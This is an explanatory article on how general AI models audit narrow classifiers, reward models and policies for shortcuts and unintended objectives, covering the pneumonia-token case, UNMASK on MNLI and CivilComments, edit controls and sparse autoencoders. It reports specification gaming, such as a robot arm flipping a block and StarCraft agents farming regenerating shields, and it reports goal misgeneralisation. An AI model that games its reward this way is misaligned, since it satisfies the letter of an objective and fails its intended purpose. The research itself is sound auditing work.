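# Using general AI models to find unintended objectives in narrow AI systems

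## What narrow systems learn by mistake and what an audit must show

A narrow AI system is a model built for one task, such as a classifier that looks for disease in X-rays, a reward model that grades another model's answers, or a control policy that steers a robot. Its makers rarely write down the rule it should follow. They supply examples or rewards, and training adjusts the model's parameters until it scores well. Sometimes the model learns a rule that its makers never intended but that scores just as well on their tests. Finding such rules takes specialists a lot of effort, and researchers now also use general AI models for this work, usually large language models with tools. In these audits, the general model is the auditor and the narrow system is the target. The auditor examines the target's training data, predictions, weights or fine-tuning changes and reports what rule the target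 follows.

### The hospital in the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest radiographs and tested them across three American hospital systems. They trained one network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

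Oddly, the same network scored lower on each hospital's images alone than on the mixture, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model that can tell the hospitals apart can do well on the mixture by scoring every Mount Sinai image higher. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images by hospital alone, without using their content, gave an AUC of 0.861. At those rates, about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC match a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia against an NIH image without it, and ranking by hospital orders all of them correctly. Nearly all the other pairs come from a single hospital, where this ranking does no better than chance and gets half credit.

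A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps showed it responding to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. It is an inference that the pneumonia networks also exploited the token, or any other trace of origin in the images, though many retellings state that the pneumonia classifier itself read the token. The inference is a good one because the researchers also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

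The held-out test could not catch this because its images came from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. The hospital predicted the label there just as it had in training, so relying on it still improved the test score.

### Shortcuts, gamed specifications and misgeneralised goals

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location instead, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer distinguished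 stars from moons.

A proxy objective is a rule or goal that matches the intended one on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. Policies and reward models can learn proxy objectives, as can classifiers and predictors. In a classifier or predictor, a proxy objective is called a shortcut, and the model relies on an easy cue instead of the property it should detect.

Systems that learn from reward can also go wrong because the reward itself is faulty. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues,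 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes a case from StarCraft II. Designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some shields regenerate, and the agents learned to let them recover and then hit them again.

In goal misgeneralisation the written objective is right and the system learns a different one anyway. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters. Shields gave protection but earned nothing. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and during those steps monsters were almost always about. In test episodes of 200 steps the agent often outlived the monsters, and it went on gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents that trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have the fault. (The CoinRun experiments,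 the standard example of this failure in a video game, belong with the audits of trained policies.)

This difference determines where an auditor should look. When a system games its specification, an auditor can find the flaw by comparing the reward function with the brief, the written statement of what the system is supposed to do. When a goal misgeneralises, the reward function seems correct, and the evidence is in the situations that training left out. The pneumonia classifiers are closer to the second case, because the problem came from how disease and hospital were correlated in the data, not from a mistaken instruction.

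A target can have an unintended objective without wanting anything. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can read it as performing that task well, and their definition requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it. For a classifier that turns an image into one number, "objective" is only shorthand for a rule that predicts its outputs. The term is more informative for a policy, which can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. One of Shah and colleagues' agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully even as its reward kept falling. "Follow the partner" predicts this behaviour, while "visit the spheres in order" and "the agent is broken" do not.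 This is still a claim about behaviour, and several goals can fit the same recorded behaviour.

### Two rules that training cannot tell apart

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) trains small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each request asks for a certain dose to the tumour, caps the dose at the hottest spot, and limits the dose to the jawbone. If the tumour dose conflicts with the cap or the jaw limit, no plan can satisfy the request, and the network should escalate it to a physicist. If every training request with a jaw conflict also has a cap conflict, the intended rule, "escalate on either conflict", gives the same answers in training as a simpler one, "escalate on a cap conflict". More data of the same kind does not help distinguish the two rules, because they agree on all of it.

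| Cap conflict | Jaw conflict | In the training data | Intended rule | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | plan | plan |
| yes | no | yes | escalate | escalate |
| yes | yes | yes | escalate | escalate |
| no | yes | never | escalate | plan |

The two rules disagree on exactly those requests that have a jaw conflict alone. The training data contains no such requests, so any measure of error is the same for both rules, however many cases there are. A random held-out split contains none either. In a clinic where they make up 3% of requests, the simpler rule would send 3% of all requests down the wrong path after a perfect test result. The real networks, which had two further rules to learn, made the same mistake. After 60,000 training requests in which the jaw conflict never appeared alone, all four networks caught 0% of the test requests in which only the jaw rule applied,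 and 100% of every other family in that test set.

When several rules fit the data equally well, the architecture, the optimiser or sometimes luck determines which one a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. They found that models differing only in their random seed can learn different shortcuts. An audit therefore applies to only one trained model, and a model retrained on the same data needs a new audit. They distinguish underspecification from a worse problem, in which the intended rule scores lower on the held-out data because the unwanted cue carries real information about the label. The two-hospital pneumonia data appear to be an example, and picking the model with the best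 score on them selects for the shortcut.

Sending the network a single request with a jaw conflict and no cap conflict would expose the simpler rule, but it is hard to know to send that particular request.

### Four claims an audit can make

An auditor who writes that a classifier "uses the marker" could mean any of four things, and each needs more evidence than the last.

The easiest claim to establish is that a cue correlates with the label, since checking it takes only the labelled data. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, contradict it or do neither, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives this figure to point out that it doesn't show whether a model trained on MNLI uses "never" at all. The paper tested two language models trained on MNLI, BERT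 and RoBERTa, and found that BERT used cues for contradiction that RoBERTa ignored, even though the correlations in their training data were identical.

Reliance is the stronger claim that the target's output changes because the cue changes. The usual test is a counterfactual edit, a minimal change to an input that removes one cue and leaves the correct answer the same. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) ran this direct test, which was never done for the metal token, on classifiers of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. When they swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative images, the predictions shifted towards the marker's usual class. Because any edit may disturb a network, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which moved the predictions significantly less.

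An audit must show that a cue affects the model's predictions, not just that the model encodes it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) recovered patients' ages from the internals of chest X-ray classifiers that had never trained on age, with an error of about 12 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average. But how strongly a model encoded age was a poor guide to how much its predictions depended on it. Finding the cue in the input is not enough either. As Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, anyone can spot a mention of gender in a résumé, but they must examine the screening model's computation to tell whether that mention affected the score.

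Once an auditor has shown that a system relies on a cue, whether that reliance is a fault depends on the brief. Age and sex change the risk of many diseases, and Brown and colleagues warn that removing such information can make a clinical model worse. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews how researchers decide that a correlation is bad and finds four standards in use: the cue is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. The metal token is bad by all four standards, which makes it a slightly misleading example, because other cues are bad by some standards but not others. For example, a cue that no radiologist uses might be a discovery. So a claim that reliance departs from the brief needs a brief detailed enough to specify which cues are allowed.

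The last claim is that the departure matters in use. To support it, the auditor needs to know what inputs the target will receive once deployed. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains are common in X-rays labelled with that condition. A classifier that relies on drains may also do well at new hospitals, but Zech and colleagues point out that in an emergency department it could miss patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain yet. Good results on outside data are therefore less reassuring than they seem. DeGrave and colleagues likewise suspected that part of the performance their classifiers kept at new hospitals came from cues that remain predictive there, such as the patient's sex and position.

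Newer models also seem to use chest drains as a shortcut, though the evidence is weaker. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied the image encoder of a medical vision-language model. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was slightly higher on images with drains (0.840) than on those without (0.812). They interpreted the way confidence built up through the layers as a sign of a shortcut. However, they did not test the model on images with the drains edited out, so the study does not show that it relies on them. Some of the drain labels were also wrong.

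Harm can also occur without being caused by the suspected cue. Brown and colleagues studied a skin-disease model that encoded age strongly and missed acne far more often in older patients. When they varied how strongly the model encoded age, the disparity did not change systematically. An auditor who had seen only the encoding and the harm would probably have wrongly concluded that one caused the other.

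### What the auditor receives

Audits differ most in what the auditor can access. Labelled training data can only support claims of correlation, because the data doesn't include the target. Black-box access lets the auditor query the target and see its outputs. The auditor can then use counterfactual edits to test whether the target relies on a cue, but only for cues they think to edit. White-box access adds the weights or internal activations. The weights determine the target's behaviour on every input, including inputs nobody has thought to try, but people rarely read them directly because tracing even one mechanism is laborious. With an earlier version of the model, the auditor can use model diffing, which compares the model before and after further training. This narrows the search to what the training changed, but it will miss any fault that both versions share. None of the four includes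 the brief, so someone has to supply it separately or the auditor has to guess it.

A general model is useful here mainly because someone has to think of the cue that a narrow system might be using. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and one department's images were archived with inverted colours. A network could tell the two departments apart with 100% accuracy, and their pneumonia rates differed. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they went through images by hand, and no standard list of suspected cues would have included it. A general model can look through many examples and propose cues that nobody listed. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, a language model writes these proposals as small programs that can be run over the whole dataset. A general model can also use background knowledge to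 judge which cues should matter. Its training text covers both pneumonia and radiographic markers, so it can recognise that a marker is not a reason to diagnose disease.

That knowledge does not guarantee good judgement. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a general multimodal model had to tell normal chest radiographs from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and monitor leads. An auditor that relies on the same shortcut as its target might well miss the fault or justify it as sound medicine.

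So researchers need to test auditors too. They usually plant a known flaw in a target and see whether the auditor finds it. They also include clean controls, targets without a planted flaw, to count how often the auditor reports flaws that aren't there. Without these controls, an auditor that reported a flaw in every target would look perfect. How far a positive verdict can be trusted also depends on how common flaws are among the systems under audit. Researchers also need to check that the controls are actually clean. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks without the planted confound as controls, and testing showed that each made between 2,742 and 5,803 errors of its own. Without that test, they would have counted an auditor's correct reports about those networks as false alarms.

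## Finding a text classifier's shortcuts from its training data

Text classifiers are a good place to start because a language model can read their training examples directly. Before language models were much help with this, Wang and Culotta trained a classifier to separate genuine words from spurious ones (*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, 2020). They counted a word as genuine if replacing it would probably change the correct label. Their classifier handled only single words, and a person had to label some words first.

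Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used a language model to describe how two collections of text differ. They showed GPT-3 five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how one group differed from the other. Five texts can easily mislead, so they gathered 60 descriptions from different samples and used a second model to check each one on 400 pairs of texts. On 54 classification datasets, the best version's top five descriptions included one close to a human-written description 76% of the time. For the contradictions in MNLI, the system returned "contains a negative statement", which was already a known shortcut. In a collection of text messages, it found that spam had more hyperlinks. The researchers then ran ten of their own work messages containing links through a RoBERTa spam classifier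 that was 99% accurate on data like its training set. It classified all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed.

Removing the links tested whether the classifier relied on them, but the researchers did this by hand and for only one cue. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a statement of what the user wanted to learn and held back half of each collection to check the descriptions on unseen texts. They warn that their system finds correlations rather than causes. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to automate the whole process, from proposing cues to testing whether a particular classifier relies on them.

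### Cues written as code

UNMASK starts with 5,000 training examples, balanced across the labels. GPT-4o receives 40 of them at a time, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns that recur in the batch but that the task doesn't require. For each pattern, it writes a description and a Python expression that is true or false for any example. The expression for negation, for instance, is true if the second sentence contains any of 21 words, including "no", "never" and "didn't".

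On MNLI this gave 625 candidates. Removing near-identical descriptions left 395. Many expressions had bugs, so the system runs each one on the examples it was based on. A second model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the results fit the description, and GPT-4o rewrites the expressions that fail. After two rounds of checking and rewriting, 301 candidates remained. Merging those that had similar descriptions and were true of mostly the same examples left 172.

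A language model could instead read every text and decide whether the cue is present. Zhong, Snell and colleagues found that their checking model was less reliable than a simple rule at spotting hyperlinks. Newer models do better, but Ravuru and Srivastava measured only 93.9% agreement between Qwen3-32B and a program over ten simple test cues, and 84.8% for cues that combined conditions or involved a negation. An expression always gives the same answer for the same text, and running it on a whole dataset takes almost no compute. It can also confirm later that an edit has removed the cue.

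Another benefit is that anyone can compare the code with its description. One cue from MNLI is described as "contradictory absolutes" in both sentences, but its expression is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the other has no absolute term. The statistics for this cue are sound, but they apply to the expression, not the description.

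### Which cues go with which label

Labels come in at the next step. Suppose that, among examples with a cue, *a* have a certain label and *b* do not, and that among examples without the cue, *c* have the label and *d* do not. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label in the two groups:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the cue carries no information about the label. For the negation cue, the published coverage and precision imply roughly these counts in the 1,500 examples held out for checking:

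| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in second sentence | 158 | 140 |
| No negation word | 342 | 860 |

The odds of a contradiction are 158 to 140 (1.13) with a negation word and 342 to 860 (0.40) without one, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.84. The reported value is 2.86, and the difference is rounding. (The paper's introduction gives 2.86 as the figure for "never" alone, but in the detailed results it belongs to the whole list of 21 words.)

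Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if cue and label were unrelated. With 172 cues and three labels there are 516 tests, so at the usual 5% level about 26 pairs could pass by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by ranking the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finding the last rank *i* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and accepting every pair up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted pairs should be flukes.

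UNMASK does this on 70% of the examples and repeats the test on the other 30%. A cue needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. UNMASK also discards cues that are true of more than 90% of a label's examples, because such a cue may be part of what the label means. It then groups cues that tend to occur together, keeps the best one from each group, and passes on the ten with the highest scores. The score weighs odds ratio, coverage and precision equally.

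A large odds ratio can come from very few examples. The highest on MNLI, 10.01, was for sentence pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. The cue's coverage and precision imply that only about six of the 1,500 held-out examples had it, five of them contradictions.

### Editing the cue out

The steps so far don't use the classifier. UNMASK first screens each cue using real examples where the cue and the correct label disagree, such as sentence pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If the classifier relies on negation, it should wrongly predict "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for pairs without negation. On MNLI, all ten cues passed this screen with both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing is weak evidence that the classifier relies on a cue, since sentences with negation may differ from other sentences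 in many ways.

The main test uses counterfactual edits, which GPT-4o writes. After an edit, the cue's expression must be false, and Qwen3-32B, which isn't told the intended label, must arrive at the same label independently. Edits that fail go back to GPT-4o with feedback. For each accepted edit, the system measures how the classifier's probability for the associated label *y* changes between the original text *x* and the edited text *x′*:

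$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)$$

If BERT gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.80 after it, the shift is −0.10, or a fall of 10 percentage points. UNMASK counts a classifier as relying on a cue if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran this test on three training runs of each model, and the verdicts were the same every time. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The drops in the table are averages over the three runs, apparently for BERT.

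| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Fall (points) | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | both |
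| Negation word in second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in just one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
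| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | neither |

A cue's odds ratio poorly predicted whether the models relied on it. The three cues with the lowest odds ratios affected both models, while RoBERTa failed the test for the two cues with the highest odds ratios.

For the cue in the last row, "not shown" would be a fairer verdict than "not used". The average fall of 7.4 points is larger than the falls for two cues that passed. The test had only 27 pairs and, by the paper's own estimate, about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

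The nine cues BERT learned are closer to three shortcuts in several versions, since three measure word overlap and five involve negative or absolute words, leaving one other. When an example contains more than one cue, GPT-4o removes them together, and the whole fall is attributed to each. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured fall is therefore an upper bound on any one cue's contribution.

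MNLI is also a rather easy dataset for testing shortcut discovery. Researchers have written about its negation shortcut since 2018, and GPT-4o's training text almost certainly covered that work. The prompt also gives word overlap and length ratios as examples of properties that an expression may check, and those are two of the three kinds of shortcut that UNMASK found.

### Sentiment words and insults

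A good reliance test should not report shortcuts where none exist. Ravuru and Srivastava checked this with two sentiment datasets, SST-2 (mostly single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (whole reviews). The statistical stages picked ten cues from each, nearly all of them lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". The average odds ratios were 4.94 for SST-2 and 5.14 for IMDB. Only five cues from SST-2 and eight from IMDB occurred often enough to test. The edits confirmed none of them, with average shifts of 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 for IMDB.

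This is the right answer because a counterfactual edit has to leave the review negative. "Terrible" is a genuine cue by Wang and Culotta's standard, since changing it to "wonderful" would change the correct label. The edit must therefore replace "terrible" with another expression of dislike. A classifier that responds to the dislike should keep its prediction, while one that relies on the particular word would change it. So the result doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment words, although the paper's appendix describes them as correlations that models "have learned to ignore".

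This result is fairly modest evidence that the test avoids false alarms. It comes from one training run of one model, and IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so a review usually has plenty of other evidence of its sentiment left after an edit. SST-2 sentences average 19 tokens, which makes them a harder test, but that test covered only five cues. Even if all 13 results were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%.

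CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, gave very different results. Its annotations record whether a comment mentions any of eight identity groups. UNMASK didn't use these annotations, but six of UNMASK's ten cues contained identity words, covering every group except "male" and "female". Ranking single words by how strongly they go with a label gave a top ten of only insults, which covered none of the eight groups. Individual insults probably rank above individual identity words, whereas a language model can combine a dozen religious or ethnic terms into one cue.

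Both classifiers relied on all ten cues. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points in a representative run. Under a stricter test that removed one cue at a time, the interjection cue no longer passed with BERT.

The largest fall was for words such as "idiot" and "stupid". The edits were meant to keep the comments toxic without these words, but BERT mostly stopped recognising them as toxic. It had learned to detect insulting words better than other forms of abuse. It seems odd to call these words a shortcut, because insults make a comment toxic much as "terrible" makes a review negative. But relying on them would be a fault if the classifier's brief included hostility in polite language.

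### Using the cues to repair a classifier

If a cue causes errors, reducing the classifier's reliance on it should improve its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Ravuru and Srivastava used the expressions to divide the CivilComments training data into groups with and without each cue, balanced the groups, and retrained only BERT's final layer. Accuracy in the worst of 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic comments for each of the eight identities) rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% in the worst group with the same kind of retraining, but it needed people to label the groups.

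Most of this gain came from finding the cues, and little from the reliance test. Using all ten cues gave 70.7%, and dropping the one that failed the stricter test added 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. Single-word cues that went through the same statistical filter gave 68.2%.

The ranking also depends on the repair method. With product of experts, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that is given only the cues, single-word cues reached 69.3% and UNMASK's cues reached 66.0%. For all eight groups, UNMASK's cues made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones than simpler sets of cues did, so choosing between them requires deciding which kind of error is worse.

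For MNLI, the natural check is HANS, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which word overlap often suggests the wrong answer. BERT scored 52.4% before repair, barely better than guessing, and 65.0% after the best repair method. RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.6%. But single-word cues had already brought BERT to 60.5% in one run. With the same repair method, UNMASK's cues brought it to 63.8% on average, and the scores varied by about 4 points between runs. On IMDB, where the edits had confirmed no cues, retraining on the unconfirmed ones barely changed accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

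An auditor without access to a classifier's weights can't retrain it but can still correct its predictions. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use another model to produce versions of each input with different values of the shortcut cue, then take a weighted average of the classifier's predictions. They prove that the right averaging weights exist but depend on the training distribution, so in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test data alone. Their practical version selects among several weightings and comes close to the performance of models fine-tuned on balanced data. The auditor has to discover the shortcut before using this method.

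### What else an edit changes

The reliance verdicts all depend on the edits, so Ravuru and Srivastava had a graduate-level reviewer check 100 of the accepted edits. The correct label was unchanged in 94 of them, 45 of the 50 from MNLI and 49 of the 50 from CivilComments.

Five bad edits in 50 are enough to matter on MNLI, because the effects there are small. Suppose that a flawless classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 100% before each edit, and that a tenth of the edits accidentally turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. The classifier correctly changes its answer on those, so its average probability of "contradiction" falls by 10 points. BERT's probability fell by between 6.7 and 10.1 points on the contradiction cues it was found to use. The errors the reviewer found were of this kind, but they were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", and on a lenient reading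 all 50 edits were fine.

RoBERTa provides an accidental control because both models received the same edited texts. If the edits had really changed many labels, RoBERTa's predictions should have shifted too. For the three cues that only BERT used, RoBERTa's average shift stayed below 3 points, so changed labels can't explain much of BERT's shift on those cues. This check isn't available for the cues that shifted both models' predictions.

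Edits can also remove too little. In the paper's worked example, the second sentence denies that any temples in Nepal take the pagoda form. GPT-4o replaced its "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The expression for negation is now false because "cannot" isn't one of its 21 words, but the sentence still contains a negation. If BERT responds to negation in general, edits like this one will lead to an underestimate of how much it relies on negation.

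A harder problem is that any rewording may change a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence, as a control, changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first result alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study of how patient gender and writing style affect medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The stricter test can still find real effects, since it clearly detected gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from their biographies.

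DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of their X-rays as well as the markers, but UNMASK has no such control. It compares the edited text only with the original. The examples are from the classifier's own training data and have the label that the cue predicts, so the classifier is usually already confident in that label, and almost any change to the text can only lower its probability. On MNLI, the probability fell most for the word-overlap cues, which also need the most rewriting because an editor must replace most of the words that the two sentences share. The near-zero shifts on sentiment data suggest that rewording alone doesn't always have a large effect, but those edits probably changed a much smaller share of the text.

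The missing control would be easy to add. GPT-4o could paraphrase each example to the same extent while keeping the cue, and the cue's expression could be used to check that the cue is still there. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, instead has a language model rewrite a text to change one attribute and then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the two rewrites rather than comparing one rewrite with the original. Both rewrites have been through the language model, so many of the side effects of rewriting cancel.

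### Cues about meaning

Some shortcuts can't be written as a Python expression. An expression can count words or compare lengths, but it can't detect whether a comment is sarcastic or whether an expert wrote a review. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the things their system can't detect.

They ran only the discovery and statistical stages on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that pairs preferred answers with rejected ones. There was no target, so the results are only correlations in the data. In the mathematics subset, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred answer, though it has no bearing on whether the solution is correct. In the safety subset, refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161. (No rejected answer in the held-out data had this cue, so the raw ratio would be infinite,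 and 161 must reflect some adjustment for the empty cell.) Refusing such a request is often right, so this cue is probably legitimate, like "terrible" in a film review. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates was significant. Either the preferred answers share no surface pattern, or the expressions couldn't capture it.

Sparse autoencoders can find such cues. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a text's numerical representation from a few features in a large set, and each feature tends to match one recognisable concept. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) applies one to preference data, where people choose between two answers, and finds features such as "answers directly without clarifying questions", which would be hard to detect by matching words. It separates the features that differ between the two answers from those that explain the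 choice.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced the general method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They train an autoencoder on the texts, use regression to select the features that best predict a label, and then have a language model describe each selected feature. Across three datasets, 45 of their 60 descriptions were significant predictors on held-out texts, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. An older analysis of speeches in the US Congress had found that the phrase "oil companies" was associated with Democrats. Their method returned "criticizes oil companies", which also captures the attitude. Because the language model labels only the selected features, a run on the speeches cost $1.29, compared with $11 and $70 for two methods that had a language model check every candidate on the training texts.

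Movva and colleagues also work out how much a loose description can cost. Let *Z* be 1 when a feature is active and *Ẑ* be 1 when its description is true of the text. The predictiveness *S* of each is the difference in the average label *Y* (between 0 and 1) with and without it:

$$S(Z) = \left|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|, \qquad S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta$$

Here *δ* measures how badly the description matches the feature, and it is zero for a perfect match. If a feature is highly predictive and its description is accurate, the description must be predictive too. This guarantee is weaker for loose descriptions, such as the "contradictory absolutes" above.

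Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether they could discover correlations planted in a set of texts. They hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, then searched for pairs of features that often occurred together but had unrelated meanings. The search recovered the planted combinations. A language model given the same texts found them inconsistently, and its answers depended on the order of the texts. On CivilComments, the search linked offensive language to race and religion, as well as gender, which UNMASK had missed. They also found that, in the training data for the language model Tulu 3, a particular format of maths prompt often appeared with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to produce the phrase in response to that format.

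A correlation in the whole dataset may also come from a third factor, as it did with the two hospitals. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends Movva and colleagues' method so that it selects features while accounting for factors the researcher names. In clinical notes from two hospitals, for example, this could separate phrases that go with a disease from phrases that merely go with one hospital. The method can only account for factors that someone has recorded.

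Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. That suits their role here, which is to find possible shortcuts. To test whether the classifier relies on one, someone still has to edit the texts and measure how the classifier's output changes. This is harder when a program can't check for the cue. For example, a language model has to judge whether an edited speech still criticises oil companies, and its mistakes introduce errors into the test.

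## Finding what image and sound classifiers rely on

Ravuru and Srivastava could check with one line of code that an edit had removed "never" from a sentence, but there is no equally simple way to check that an edit has removed a beach from a photograph. To audit an image classifier, a general model needs other models to generate, edit and describe pictures, and each of them can make mistakes.

### Testing a cue with new images

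Suppose a bird detector gives higher scores to birds on beaches. The auditor is a multimodal language model agent that writes and runs code. It can get the detector's score for any image, look up the real photographs that score highest, generate images from a description, and edit existing ones.

The agent might start with the highest-scoring photographs. If most of them show gulls on sand, the detector could be responding to the beach, the water, the white feathers or the open sky. The agent then generates images of a gull in a car park and a brown bird on a beach. If the brown bird scores 0.80 and the gull 0.08, the setting probably matters more than the colour. Next, the agent can replace the sand with grass in one of the beach photographs, which tests the setting while keeping the same bird. It continues testing until one description fits all the scores.

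*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an early agent of this kind built on GPT-4V. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can get an image description from a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. The researchers mostly tested MAIA on single neurons inside vision models. They also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour and asked people which of two descriptions of a neuron was more accurate. People preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time over one from MILAN, an older method that labels a fixed set of top-scoring images without running experiments. They preferred MAIA's description 53% of the time over one from human experts who used the same tools.

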